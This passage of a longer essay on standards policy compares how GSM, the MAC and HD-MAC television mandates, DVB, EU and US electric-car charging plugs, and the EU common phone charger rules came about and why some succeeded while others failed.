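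Operators signed the GSM Memorandum of Understanding in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. Hillebrand (2007), in *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development*, counts 15 operators from 13 countries among the first signatories, and the rest of Western Europe's operators signed later that year. Temple, who led the drafting, says the eight-page document came down to two promises, that each operator would base its next network on the agreed standard and that it would open that network in 1991. Manufacturers could now invest because they knew that a large group of customers would buy the same product at about the same time.

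The operators backed the promise with purchases. GSM's engineers rushed to finish about 3,000 pages of specifications so that operators could ask for bids in 1988, and by that autumn the operators had signed ten contracts. Hillebrand and colleagues call this the point of no return. The first commercial networks opened in 1992, a year late, and GSM had more than a million users by the end of 1993.

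Dupuis says that the European Commission supported a single standard but "did not help much", because its experts doubted that the group would reach agreement and questioned whether digital technology would work. Hillebrand and colleagues likewise attribute GSM's success to the standards work and the operators' voluntary commitment. Temple is more generous. *GSM MOU* (Temple 2007) lists the spectrum directive first among the things that created the market, and also credits governments for awarding licences to pairs of competing operators on the condition, in effect, that they build GSM. Dupuis is probably right that the Commission hardly influenced the technical choice. But the Commission had proposed the directive that reserved frequencies for GSM, and an operator that wanted to abandon GSM in 1990 would have had no other use for those frequencies.

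Governments were more involved in GSM than its memorandum suggests. Signing was nominally voluntary, but most of the operators that signed were state-owned, and governments decided who could use the airwaves. *The GSM standard* (Pelkmans, 2001) attributes the success to coordination between public and private bodies at several levels, and contrasts this with the uncooperative American process.

### Four digital standards in America

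The United States had started with a more uniform system than Europe. In the early 1980s the FCC approved a single analogue standard, AMPS, for the whole country, while in Europe only the Nordic countries took it for granted that a phone would work across their borders. But in 1994 the United States allocated 120 MHz of new spectrum for digital phones and let each operator choose its technology. Operators built networks to four digital standards, including GSM and CDMA. In CDMA, which the American firm Qualcomm championed, many phones transmit at once on the same wide channel, and the receiver uses a code to pick out each one.

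In *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003) examine the common view that Europe's mandate was a great success and America's free choice a failure. They accept that Europe was faster. Every European country had at least one GSM operator by March 1995, when the FCC had only just finished its first auction of the new spectrum. But the late auction held America back regardless of its policy on standards, so Europe's lead in users is weak evidence for the mandate.

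They also argue that a common standard matters less for phones than for most products with network effects. A CDMA subscriber can call a GSM subscriber as long as their networks are connected. The standard determines only which networks a handset can use. By 2003 three of the American standards had nearly equivalent nationwide coverage, so few customers would have noticed the difference unless they changed operator or travelled abroad. Roaming was worth much more in Europe, where a day's drive could cross three countries. This suggests that Europe had more to gain from a mandate than America did.

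According to Gandal and colleagues, a single standard can lower prices by letting manufacturers spread their costs over more phones and network equipment, but price competition tends to be stronger between rival standards, at least early on. They did not measure which effect was larger. They also leave open which policy did more good overall, partly because the two continents differed in other rules, such as whether the caller paid for a call to a mobile phone.

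The American policy has a stronger case on innovation. CDMA succeeded despite GSM's head start, and its networks offered more and better data services than GSM networks. If the FCC had imposed a standard when Europe was choosing GSM, CDMA would probably have had no large market. Both main next-generation standards, CDMA2000 and the European-backed WCDMA, use coding derived from CDMA, so Europe benefited from an experiment that its own rules would not have allowed in the GSM bands. If the United States had also mandated GSM, the next generation might have come later or worked less well.

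Gandal and colleagues worried that Europe was repeating its approach with less success. The Community required operators to launch third-generation services by the end of 2002, but no operator in its member states met that deadline with WCDMA. In January 2003 CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide and WCDMA had 160,000. This comparison overstates CDMA2000's lead, because existing CDMA networks could upgrade to it fairly easily, while WCDMA needed new equipment and had launched only in late 2001. The whole industry adopted a single system, LTE, for the fourth generation.

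They also found a bias in the way Europe wrote its standards. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body that took over GSM in 1989, required 71% of the vote to pass a proposal and weighted each firm's vote by its European turnover. Qualcomm had almost no European revenue, so it had almost no say. It appealed to American and European regulators, and the Community relaxed its rule slightly, but most European operators still chose WCDMA.

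### A satellite mandate with a gap

European television was as divided as European telephones. France used a colour system called SECAM, and most of its neighbours used PAL. In the early 1980s the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of broadcasters, designed a family of signals called MAC for the coming satellite services. MAC sent brightness and colour separately, which gave a cleaner picture, and carried the sound digitally. Satellites could carry programmes across the continent, so a common signal would also have ended the split between PAL and SECAM.

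*Council Directive 86/529/EEC* (1986) required member states to ensure that direct satellite broadcasters used only MAC. The Council of the European Communities hoped that a large single market would make European set makers more competitive and that programmes with several soundtracks would encourage a European identity. But the requirement applied only to the frequencies that a 1977 conference had assigned to broadcasting satellites, from 11.7 to 12.5 GHz, and satellites could also reach homes on neighbouring frequencies meant for telecommunications. Wood, who worked at the EBU, writes in *Satellites, science and success* (1995) that his colleagues had welcomed the news of a directive until they saw the final text. He blames the loophole on the compromises needed for unanimity.

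In Britain, the gap helped one satellite broadcaster launch ahead of its rival. British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB) held a British licence for three channels and had to use MAC. Rupert Murdoch's Sky rented space on Astra, a Luxembourg satellite that Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, described as medium-powered, with 16 channels. Astra used the lower frequencies, so Sky could broadcast in PAL to receivers built from cheap, proven circuits, as Tekkiepix's *MAC* explains. When Sky launched in February 1989, BSB was still waiting for MAC chips, which its German supplier found very hard to make.

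BSB went on air in April 1990, according to Tekkiepix's *BSB how to blow a billion*. It had promised receiving equipment for under £200, but its receivers cost £400 and installation about £100 more. The mandate burdened only BSB, because Sky had not followed it. The two companies merged that November, and Sky's system survived.

### High definition, too late

Manufacturers meanwhile developed HD-MAC, a high-definition version of MAC. They were worried about Japan, which had worked on high-definition television for at least 15 years and began pressing in 1986 for its format to become the world standard. Elliott, in *High Definition TV*, describes how the European Community won a delay in the decision on a world standard so that its firms could catch up. He thought this left little chance of a single standard.

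HD-MAC took about five years to develop. By then a high-definition set cost so much that a buyer would have needed a large bank loan, and the screen was dim. The EBU showed HD-MAC pictures of an Olympic Games in public places and found that people liked them but would not pay anything near the likely price of a set. Broadcasters, under growing competition, saw no reason to make programmes for an audience without sets. Digital compression improved many times over during those five years.

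The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/38/EEC* (1992) was meant to fix the 1986 directive. It acknowledged that the earlier law had produced a "dual market", with MAC on one type of satellite and mostly PAL and SECAM on the other. The new rules covered both types of satellite, but applied differently to each kind of service.

| Television service | Rule from 1992 |
|---|---|
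| High definition, not fully digital | HD-MAC only |
| Wide-screen by satellite, not fully digital | D2-MAC only (an ordinary-definition version of MAC) |
| Standard-shape picture by satellite, new after 1 January 1995 | D2-MAC, with PAL or SECAM allowed alongside it, but only once the Council had agreed funding |
| Standard-shape picture by satellite, already running | No duty to change |
| Fully digital by satellite | Any system that ETSI had standardised |

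The popular channels could therefore stay in PAL, and anyone with a digital system could avoid MAC. The only rule that would have applied to new mainstream channels, the D2-MAC duty, depended on funding that every member state had a say in. The Independent reported that at a ministers' meeting in late 1992 Britain, with support from Denmark and some of the poorer countries, blocked 850 million ecu (the Community's unit of account), or £685 million, for HD-MAC and wide-screen television. Britain thought that nobody wanted high-definition television and that subsidies would distort any future market. France and the Netherlands wanted to help Thomson and Philips recover some of what they had spent. Blocking the money also kept the D2-MAC duty from taking effect.

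Philips then decided not to go ahead with high-definition sets unless it could be sure of programmes for them. Early in 1993 Martin Bangemann, the responsible commissioner, said that Europe could drop MAC in favour of digital standards. Homer (1993), in *Europe's television set blows a pounds 2bn fuse*, reported in May that the Community had officially abandoned HD-MAC. The article cites an estimate that taxpayers had spent more than 625 million ecu (£496 million) on it, and a consultant's estimate that European companies had invested about £2 billion in high-definition television.

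In July 1993 the Council agreed a smaller plan that supported wide-screen programmes in any transmission standard. European Sources Online puts the plan's budget at 228 million ecu, about a quarter of the sum Britain had blocked. By the end of 1995, 39 stations in 13 countries had broadcast 50,000 hours of wide-screen programmes. So subsidies could get broadcasters to adopt wide-screen pictures once they no longer had to change their transmission standard as well.

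### The industry writes its own digital standard

From late 1991, broadcasters, set makers and regulators discussed how to introduce digital television. Ulrich Reimers, who chaired their technical working group, wrote in *European perspectives on digital television broadcasting* (1993) that the new standard should draw on the experience with MAC to secure a "market-driven success". In September 1993 the participants signed a memorandum of understanding in Bonn and became the Digital Video Broadcasting project (DVB). *Europe Closer to High-Definition TV* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) counted 85 members. By the end of 1995 there were about 180.

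DVB's commercial committees decided what a service should do for viewers and what it should cost, and its technical committee worked alongside them. The members began with satellite television, where governments regulated lightly and the engineering was easiest, and finished that specification in about six months. They aimed for a price of 450 ecu for the receiver, a set-top box that worked with the television a viewer already owned. One satellite channel could carry six to ten programmes instead of one. According to DVB's *History*, the French pay-television company Canal Plus launched Europe's first DVB service in spring 1995.

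DVB was also lucky that an international committee called MPEG had just agreed on a method of compressing digital pictures and sound, which DVB adopted. Homer quotes the same consultant contrasting D2-MAC, which the Community had imposed, with MPEG's standard, which many companies had worked out together over years.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/47/EC* (1995) then repealed the 1992 directive and required every fully digital television service to use a transmission system that a recognised European standards body had approved. ETSI had already approved DVB's satellite and cable systems, so the law in effect endorsed them without naming DVB. It still required HD-MAC for high-definition services that were not fully digital, but this hardly mattered by then.

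DVB's members disagreed about how viewers should unlock scrambled pay-television channels. The EBU wanted a single system, so that one box could unlock every channel. Most members refused, arguing that pirates who cracked that system could unlock every channel too. They settled on a common scrambling method and an optional socket for adding other companies' systems. The 1995 directive made the scrambling method compulsory in digital receivers and required pay-television companies to offer access to other broadcasters on fair terms, but Wood still feared that viewers would need several boxes. Consensus could not remove the advantage that companies with their own pay-television systems gained from keeping rivals out.

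### Why GSM succeeded and MAC failed

Wood's own explanation is that everyone in the chain, from programme makers to viewers, has to gain from a new system. Broadcasters had designed MAC with little help from manufacturers, and manufacturers then ran the HD-MAC steering committee without broadcasters. Curwen (1994), in *High-definition Television*, similarly criticises the Community for backing "national champions" in France and the Netherlands without consulting consumers or broadcasters.

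This is only part of the answer, because GSM's operators also gave manufacturers little say. CEPT did not admit equipment makers as members, though each delegation could bring two industry experts, and their role grew only after the main choices of 1987. Manufacturers accepted GSM anyway because the operators writing the standard were their customers and had promised to buy. Nobody made such a promise for HD-MAC. The 1992 directive called for a memorandum between broadcasters, satellite operators and manufacturers but left it for later, whereas GSM's operators signed theirs before the detailed specifications existed.

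Governments also had far more control over mobile phones. No operator could build a national network without a government licence. Satellite signals cross borders, so Sky could avoid the directive by using a Luxembourg satellite on frequencies it did not cover. When mobile operators later began using another band, 1,800 MHz, ETSI extended GSM to cover it, and the memorandum's members let the new operators join. The Council did nothing similar for satellites until 1992, when millions of viewers were already watching PAL.

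The old equipment was also a stronger rival in television than in mobile phones. MAC offered a somewhat better picture, but people could watch Sky on their existing sets with a cheaper receiver. GSM let most Europeans use the same phone abroad for the first time. It still had to match the coverage of the analogue networks, as Temple points out, but few people had an analogue phone, especially in France and Germany.

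Wood also blames HD-MAC's slow development, since ideas about digital television were changing faster than engineers could finish the analogue system. But GSM took even longer, almost ten years from the first meeting to the first networks. The GSM group had time because it moved to digital technology early and postponed the choice of radio design until it had test results. The Community, by contrast, wrote an analogue television system into law in 1986, before its first services had started. Dai, Cawson and Holmes conclude in *The rise and fall of high-definition television* that the policy was not hopeless from the outset, but that the Commission persisted after failure was unavoidable. GSM succeeded partly because of its timing, since CDMA did not become a serious commercial rival until operators across Europe had built their GSM networks.

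## Plugs for charging electric cars in Europe and the United States, 2009–2026

Carmakers began selling modern electric cars in large numbers after 2010, before they had agreed on a plug for charging them. In 2014 the European Union required particular connectors at new charging points. The United States attached a similar requirement to a subsidy programme in February 2023, and by that December most carmakers had promised to switch to a different plug, designed by Tesla. Unlike the MAC directive of 1986, both laws set only a minimum, so stations could offer other connectors as well as the required one.

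### Two ways to charge a car

The grid supplies alternating current (AC), but a battery needs direct current (DC). At an AC charging point, the car converts the current with its own equipment, which has to be small and light, so a full charge usually takes hours. A DC fast charger converts the current inside the station. Jing Li's *Compatibility and Investment in the U.S. Electric Vehicle Market* (2019) reports that 30 minutes at a fast charger could restore 80% of a battery's charge, and that such a station cost roughly $50,000 to $150,000.

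The speed of AC charging also depends on the building's wiring. Many European buildings have a three-phase supply, which delivers power over three live wires, while American and Japanese homes usually have a single phase. The AC plug used in America and Japan, called Type 1, could carry only one phase, so European firms had designed two plugs of their own by 2010.

### The German plug, the French and Italian plug, and the shutter

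The German company Mennekes designed the plug that became known as Type 2, which could carry 63 amps on three phases, or about 44 kilowatts. In March 2010 the French firms Schneider Electric and Legrand and the Italian firm Scame formed the EV Plug Alliance to promote a rival, Type 3, which grew out of a Scame connector for small electric vehicles. The alliance limited its plug to 32 amps to save money, which halved the power to about 22 kilowatts. Charging a 44-kilowatt-hour battery would take at least one hour with Type 2 and two hours with Type 3, if the car could accept that much power.

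Type 3 had a shutter, a cover that kept fingers away from the contacts when nothing was plugged in. According to JETRO's *EUにおけるEV充電規格標準化の現状と国際規格基準作成に対するスタンス* (2011), a report by Japan's trade-promotion agency, twelve EU countries required such covers, so the Mennekes design could not legally be used there without changes. The requirement applied even in the charging mode that German industry recommended for new stations, in which the station switches on the power only after detecting a car, so an empty socket is not live.

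Carmakers did not divide along national lines, though the dispute is often described as Germany against France and Italy. In June 2010 their European association, ACEA, whose members included Renault, Peugeot-Citroën and Fiat, recommended the German plug, Type 2, because it made better use of three-phase power. It said it saw no reason to prefer Type 3. ACEA expected makers to add a shutter to Type 2 for the countries that required one, and all of Europe to use a single plug by 2017. A charging project in Lombardy, in northern Italy, also chose Type 2.

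So the carmakers resembled the firms in the first payoff table, except that they had little at stake in which plug won. Plug and socket makers had much more at stake, because each group had a product ready to sell. National safety rules also gave the weaker plug a protected market in twelve countries.

### A deadline without a threat

In June 2010 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to agree on a charging standard by mid-2011. CEN and CENELEC, which cover general and electrical products, would handle the plug, and ETSI would handle communications. The Commission wanted drivers to be able to charge safely anywhere in the EU with the same equipment. It feared that the International Electrotechnical Commission would approve three plugs, so it wanted the European bodies to pick one, but it expressed no preference among them.

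Missing the date carried no penalty, and the Commission had not said it would choose a plug itself if the committees failed. The deadline therefore lacked the threat that makes deadlines work in Farrell and Simcoe's model. Mennekes told JETRO's researchers in February 2011 that it expected the EU to accept both plugs, so it had little reason to compromise.

Its forecast was right for a while, as the European standards of 2012 described several plugs and sockets without choosing one for the whole continent. In January 2013 the Commission proposed a directive that would make Type 2 the common plug.

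German and Italian engineers then resolved the shutter dispute by proposing a Type 2 socket with an optional shutter, which would accept the same plug with or without it. Connector Supplier's *German-Italian Joint Proposal Offers Standardized Charging Plug for Electric Vehicles* reports that they also kept a version of Type 3 for scooters and other light vehicles, which are popular in Italy. The compromise was possible because a shutter changes only the socket, so each country could keep its own safety rule without affecting compatibility. The power limit on Type 3 would have been harder to remove, since the alliance had built the plug around it.

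### What "at least" means in the 2014 directive

Directive 2014/94/EU, adopted in October 2014, covered charging points that operators installed or renewed from November 2017. It required AC points to have "at least" Type 2 sockets or connectors, which could have shutters, and high-power DC points to have at least a Combo 2 connector.

Combo 2 is the European version of the Combined Charging System (CCS), which puts two large DC pins below an AC connector so that a car needs only one inlet. The American version adds the pins to the American AC plug and does not fit European cars.

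The words "at least" let operators add a cable for another standard, such as CHAdeMO, the Japanese fast-charging system that Nissan's cars used. The requirement applied to charging points, so carmakers could still choose any inlet. But drivers of cars with a different inlet could not count on finding a charger, so carmakers had a strong reason to conform.

*Strategies for Setting a National Electric Vehicle Charger Standard* (2023), a paper by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), describes three approaches for governments. They can accept many kinds of charger, allow only one standard, or require chargers to work with many kinds of car. The European directive combines parts of the second and third, since it picks one connector but allows others. The ICCT warns that changing course later is difficult and expensive, which is a good reason to allow other connectors.

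### Keeping the annex up to date

A 2023 regulation replaced the directive and lets the Commission amend the technical annex itself. The annex names particular editions of each standard, and engineers typically review international standards about every five years. Without the power to amend the annex, the law could become outdated, as California's boiler rules could.

The Commission made such an update in April 2025, after CEN and CENELEC recommended which standards to include. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.4.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2023/1804* (2025) applies the 2022 editions of the plug standards only to new or renovated charging points. Existing points can follow the older editions until their operators replace most of the equipment. The Commission said this would avoid the cost of scrapping working hardware.

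The Commission took a similar approach to the signals that cars and chargers exchange. Cars on the market used a 2016 communication standard, and a 2022 standard added support for sending power from the car back to the grid. New public chargers must support the newer standard from January 2027, but they must also support the older one so that existing cars can use them. The Commission may drop the requirement to support the older standard once all cars and chargers use the newer one, and it may postpone the 2027 date if the accompanying test standards are late.

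A minimum requirement is less flexible when the required connector does not suit the vehicle. The 2025 rules require public DC chargers reserved for mopeds, scooters and other light vehicles to have at least a Combo 2 connector. The CHAdeMO Association (2026), which promotes the rival Japanese system, objects that this connector is too big for many of these vehicles and works at 200 to 920 volts, while many of them have 48-volt batteries. It wants a smaller connector on ordinary-power chargers for light vehicles. The association has a commercial interest, but the voltage gap is a real problem. An operator could add the smaller connector, but would still have to buy a Combo 2 that few of its customers could use. The problem is worse for phones, the next case, because they have little room for a second socket.

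### What would one plug have been worth in America?

In the United States, all brands used the same AC charging standards, but carmakers split into three groups over fast charging. Ford, General Motors, Volkswagen and others supported CCS, but by the end of 2015 only three carmakers had built charging stations. The table is based on Li's account.

| Standard | Carmaker building stations | First American car | Range of its cars | Where the stations were |
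|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAdeMO | Nissan | Leaf, December 2010 | about 80 miles | mostly near cities |
| Tesla | Tesla | Model S, June 2012 | about 200 miles | along interstate highways |
| CCS | BMW | i3, May 2014 | about 80 miles | mostly near cities |

Economic theory leaves open whether a common standard would have helped. With separate standards, a Nissan station attracts buyers to Nissan. Carmakers may then build too many stations, because some of the sales each one gains come from rival electric brands. With a common standard, drivers can use every station, but each firm has less reason to build because a Nissan station also helps BMW sell cars.

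Li estimated the balance with a model of the American market from 2011 to 2015. Each buyer chooses between the available plug-in cars and an ordinary car. In simplified form, the value of a plug-in car to an average buyer is

V = α × log(price) + γ₁ × L + γ₂ × C + other features,

where L measures local charging and C measures how far the car can travel between cities. L gives more weight to chargers in counties where many people work, and each extra charger in a county adds less than the one before. C counts the pairs of cities that a chain of compatible fast chargers connects. No gap in the chain may exceed the car's range, and the route may be at most 30% longer than a straight line.

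Carmakers decide how many fast chargers to build and where by weighing the cost against the profit on the extra cars they would sell. The data cover registrations in 365 metropolitan areas over 20 quarters.

The main statistical difficulty is that chargers attract buyers, but firms also build chargers where they expect buyers. Li therefore looks for changes in the number of chargers that had little to do with local demand. Some came from state subsidies for charging stations, which changed at different times in different states. Others came from chargers funded by the 2009 stimulus law. The government had picked the cities for these chargers before electric cars went on sale, and permits and building work helped determine when each one opened.

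The model estimated that an adapter letting Tesla drivers use CHAdeMO stations was worth about $426 per buyer, and Tesla sold the adapter for $450. A price need not equal the average benefit, but the comparison makes the model's estimate at least plausible.

Li then simulated the same five years with a single charging standard. If every station stayed where it was, sales of cars able to use fast chargers rose by about 26,000, or 17.1%. If firms could move their stations but not change how many they built, the number of metropolitan areas with at least one station rose from 179 to 339, because firms no longer duplicated each other's networks in the most profitable cities.

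When firms in the simulation could also change the number of stations, they built about 50 fewer (2.8%). Electric car sales rose by about 100,000 (20.8%). Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, rose by about $500 million. That is roughly $1,000 for each electric car sold, well below the federal tax incentive of $2,500 to $7,500 per car.

These figures come from the January 2019 version of the paper, which gives the fall in stations as 2.8% in its abstract and results but 4.2% in its introduction. Li's *Research Statement* (2022) still puts the increase in sales at about 20%. Li's website lists a later version of the paper from August 2023.

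The simulation also suggests why the industry did not standardise by itself. With a shared plug, buyers and carmakers each gained overall, but Nissan, which had the most stations, lost about $200 million because its cars no longer had the largest local charging network to themselves. Tesla cars could use everyone else's stations, but Tesla's were 100 to 150 miles apart, too far for rivals with an 80-mile range.

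### How far to trust the estimate

The 2.8% fall in stations is probably the weakest of the main results. Li capped each firm's stations at the number it had actually built. Tesla and BMW reached that cap with or without a common standard, and the whole reduction came from Nissan. Because of the cap, the model cannot rule out that a common standard would have increased investment.

The simulation also held fixed car prices, battery ranges and which cars could fast-charge, all of which a real mandate might have changed. The model leaves out the cost of adapters and refitting old stations, so Li treats the gains as an upper limit on what would be worth spending to make the plugs compatible.

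The results also come from a very small market. Americans in metropolitan areas bought about 140,000 plug-in cars in 2015, while Fortune's *The Biden-Musk feud takes another twist as the White House backs Tesla* (2023) reports more than a million electric car sales in 2023. The benefit of a common plug could now be much bigger, or it could be smaller per car because newer cars have longer ranges and there are more chargers.

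In Li's model, a planner who required a common plug and also decided where to put every station would have raised consumer surplus by about $3 billion more than a common plug alone, while building 17.7% fewer stations than the firms did with separate plugs.

### The federal rule of 2023

In 2021 Congress provided $7.5 billion for charging and other alternative fuelling facilities, including $5 billion for the National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure (NEVI) programme, which paid states to build charging networks. Congress also told the Federal Highway Administration to write minimum standards for chargers built with the money. The agency published them on 28 February 2023, and they took effect on 30 March.

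Each fast-charging port had to be able to charge any CCS car and have at least one permanently attached American-type CCS connector. The Federal Highway Administration's *National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure Standards and Requirements* (2023) reports that there were no national standards for charging stations before the rule, and that states would often have chosen the same requirements without it. CCS looked like a safe choice because most large carmakers other than Tesla had supported it for years.

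But Tesla had already offered an alternative. In late 2022 it published its connector design, named it the North American Charging Standard, and invited other firms to use it, according to the Joint Office of Energy and Transportation's *Joint Office Supports Charging Standardization to Enhance EV Charging Experience* (2023). Ford adopted it in 2023. The ICCT reports that most other major carmakers followed, though Stellantis did not, and that the large charging networks promised to do the same.

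SAE International, which writes engineering standards for the car industry, then sped up its work on the connector. In December 2023 it published a technical report that named the connector J3400 and began turning Tesla's design into an independent standard. The next day the Biden administration opened the way for chargers with Tesla's plug to receive federal money (Ferris 2023, *US faces 'adapter hell' on way to a Tesla charging future*).

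The subsidies may have encouraged Tesla to open its design, because the 2021 law required funded stations to be widely accessible. Tesla could also expect to earn money by selling electricity to drivers of other brands. The timing fits both explanations, and neither is evidence that the government intended carmakers to adopt Tesla's connector.

### A rule that the market overtook

The 2023 rule allowed stations to install Tesla's connector beside the CCS cable, so the government's mistaken forecast did much less damage than the FCC's choice of CBS's colour television system. The drawback was a second cable at every federally funded port. The CCS cable is still useful to drivers of CCS cars, but it will become less useful as those cars leave the road.

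In 2024 the Federal Highway Administration asked for information before deciding whether to change the rule. It asked when J3400 cars and chargers would be available, whether the connector met existing safety rules, how stations would install it and how much demand for CCS would remain. It also asked about performance-based standards, which would specify a result and leave the choice of connector to industry.

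The 1893 coupler law took that approach, and the Johnson case showed its weakness. A charging rule written this way would need to specify which cars a station must be able to charge.

The agency had not settled the question when a new administration froze NEVI funding in February 2025. The freeze ended that August with new guidance, which left the technical standards unchanged. The guidance drew 43 public comments, according to the law firm blog Climate Solutions Law, and the most common complaint was that the CCS requirement no longer matched the market. Kia and Hyundai were already selling cars with Tesla-type ports, and in September Porsche and Audi drivers gained access to about 23,500 Tesla chargers through adapters. An electric vehicle industry association, the EDTA (2025), asked the agency to adopt J3400.

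The federal charging regulations were still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes them, but the funding that gave operators a reason to follow them had become less reliable. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in June that Congress had moved some unspent NEVI funds to other purposes and that a second charging programme was still frozen. The Electrification Coalition's *FHWA Proposed Rulemaking Raises Buy America EV Charger Requirement to 100%* (2026) explains that the highway agency proposed in February to raise the required American content of funded chargers from 55% to 100%. Each added condition makes the subsidy less attractive, and an operator that turns it down does not have to follow the connector rule.

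### Why Europe's minimum lasted longer

Europe's rule covers new charging points regardless of who funds them. The American rule covers only federally funded projects, and Tesla had built a large network without depending on that funding. Carmakers could gain access to that network by adopting Tesla's connector, whatever the federal rule required elsewhere. The European Commission also chose a plug that European carmakers had recommended four years before the directive, while the American agency chose CCS just before its supporters abandoned it.

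An American mandate in 2014 might have avoided years of incompatible fast chargers, but it would probably have favoured CCS and made it harder for Tesla's connector to spread. If carmakers later switched to that connector because they preferred it, the mandate would have held back a better design. But if they mainly wanted access to Tesla's stations, a common plug could have given them that access sooner. Porsche and Audi gained access with adapters before changing their ports, which suggests that the stations mattered more than the connector.

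## Phone chargers in the European Union, 2009–2026

The European Commission tried for more than ten years to get a common phone charger through voluntary agreement. Nearly every large maker adopted the agreed connector, but Apple kept its own, and in 2022 the EU passed a law requiring a common one. A rule that names one connector binds phone makers more tightly than it binds the operators of car charging stations.

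### The memorandum of 2009

Before 2009 most phones charged only with their own maker's charger, and shops sold more than 30 types of charger, according to RPA's *Common charger 2.0* (2019), a study published by the industry association DigitalEurope. The European Commission asked manufacturers for a voluntary solution "so as to avoid legislation" (press release, 2009). In June 2009 ten companies, including Nokia, Samsung and Apple, agreed to a memorandum. They made about 90% of the phones sold in the EU, according to the Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2013).

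Phone makers had less to argue about than the makers of colour television. The Register's *EU plays catch up on mobile single charger standard* (2009) reported that the industry had settled on micro-USB 18 months earlier, and that China had called for it in December 2006. The Commission therefore had to get firms to build the connector they had already chosen, rather than choose between rivals itself.

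The European Commission's *MoU regarding Harmonisation of a Charging Capability for Mobile Phones* (2009) covered phones that could exchange data over USB. It described a common charger that had a micro-USB plug and supplied 5 volts at 0.5 to 1.5 amps. In most cases, the charger had to take a phone's battery from 10% to 90% within six hours. New models had to comply one year after a technical standard became available. The memorandum expired at the end of 2012. Until then, signatories could leave at any time with immediate effect, as AI developers can with most of their voluntary safety commitments.

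CENELEC published the charger standard, EN 62684, in late 2010, and ETSI added a harmonised standard on electrical interference. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request, and products that follow one are legally presumed to comply with the rules that standard covers. In March 2011 the USB Implementers Forum, the industry group behind the USB specifications, agreed to let manufacturers using the charger standard download those specifications for free, according to PKN's *CENELEC and the USB Implementers Forum reach agreement on memorandum of understanding* (2011). The promise covering new models took effect at the end of 2011.

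### The adaptor clause

Under clause 4.2.1 of the memorandum, a maker also complied if it made available an adaptor from micro-USB to its phone's own socket. The maker did not have to include the adaptor with the phone, and the clause did not limit the adaptor's price. According to an internal European Commission briefing (2012), the clause was there mainly "to accommodate Apple".

Officials prepared the briefing for a meeting with Apple in November 2012. Apple had just launched the iPhone 5 with a new connector, Lightning, which fitted neither micro-USB chargers nor existing iPhone accessories. An adaptor cost about €20. In the briefing, officials conceded that Apple complied with the letter of the memorandum, and suggested asking the company to drop the adaptor or supply one with every product. The Commission had told complainants that it could not interfere in a private company's prices.

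Apple had a financial incentive to keep its own connector. Accessories for proprietary connectors sold for more than USB accessories, and people who owned several had a reason to buy another iPhone. Apple therefore resembled the firm in the first section that earns more by keeping its own standard even when the rest of the industry has agreed on another.

Apple's Lightning connector was less inconvenient than one might expect from the dispute, because an iPhone owner needed a different cable but could often use the same charger. DigitalEurope (2014) pointed out that phones without a micro-USB socket came with a cable that plugged into the charger.

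### What the agreement achieved

The signatories reported that 95% of the new models they launched in the first half of 2012 offered the common charging capability, though that could include phones that relied on an adaptor. The European Commission's *State of play Common Charger* (2020) says the number of charging solutions fell from more than 30 to two. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) says it fell to three, apparently because it counts micro-USB separately from its successor, USB-C, which carries much more power and can be plugged in either way up.

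The memorandum did little to reduce waste, because nearly every new phone still came with a charger, even when the buyer already had one that worked with it.

The signatories extended the agreement with letters of intent in 2013 and 2014, and it then lapsed. Also in 2014, the EU's Radio Equipment Directive gave the Commission power to require that devices work with common chargers, but did not explicitly say that the Commission could impose a single connector. Firms therefore had some reason to doubt the Commission's threat to regulate when it went back to negotiating.

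In March 2018 the industry offered a new agreement, DigitalEurope's *Memorandum of Understanding on the future common charging solution for smartphones* (2018), which called the first agreement highly effective and proposed a move to USB-C. But it covered only smartphones and wired charging, and it allowed a cable with USB-C at one end and the maker's own connector at the other, so an iPhone with a Lightning socket would have complied without an adaptor. The Commission had already found the drafts unsatisfactory. Members of the European Parliament complained of "vetoes of strong market players", and in January 2020 the Parliament called for action.

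### The estimates behind the law

The Commission proposed a law on 23 September 2021. Its impact assessment drew on a consumer survey in which 84% of people reported at least one problem with phone chargers in the previous two years. The average person owned three chargers and used two.

The assessment estimated that discarded chargers made up 11,000 tonnes of electronic waste a year, or 0.3% of the EU total. That share looks too high. The assessment also put electronic waste at about 20 kg per person a year, and in an EU of about 450 million people, 11,000 tonnes would be closer to 0.1% of the total.

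In published answers reproduced by EUbusiness, the Commission estimated savings of €250 million a year for consumers, about 180,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases and almost 1,000 tonnes of waste. The consumer savings are about 55 cents per person a year, and the waste savings are about 9% of the 11,000 tonnes.

Most of the environmental benefit came from selling devices without a charger. The assessment assumed that every 100 phones sold this way would reduce charger sales by only 61, because some buyers would get a charger separately. But Apple and Samsung, which together had about half the market, had announced in October 2020 that some new phones would come without one. The assessment forecast that 48% of phones would come without a charger by 2023 even if the EU did nothing. The benefit that depended most on the new law was therefore convenience. Agence Europe's *European Commission impact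 assessment study suggests making USB-C connectors mandatory* reported that a study for the Commission had found no option that was clearly best for consumers or the environment.

### What the directive requires

Parliament and Council agreed on a text in June 2022, less than nine months after the proposal, according to European Sources Online. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022) has applied since 28 December 2024 to phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and eight other kinds of device, and since 28 April 2026 to laptops. Any of these devices that can be charged by cable must have a USB-C socket, and the directive has no clause allowing an adaptor instead.

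Devices that charge at more than 15 watts must also support USB Power Delivery, a common method by which the charger and device exchange signals to set how much power is sent. A seller that offers a device with a charger must also offer it without one, and the packaging must show whether a charger is inside.

The EU used access to its market to enforce its charging rules. National authorities can act against a device that breaks them even if it is safe. Makers can certify their own products, which is reasonable for the socket, since any inspector can see it. But checking that a device charges properly with other makers' chargers takes more work.

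### Does the law freeze the connector?

Apple objected that requiring one connector would stifle innovation. Information Age's *iPhones may be forced to include USB-C ports* reported that the Commission went ahead anyway.

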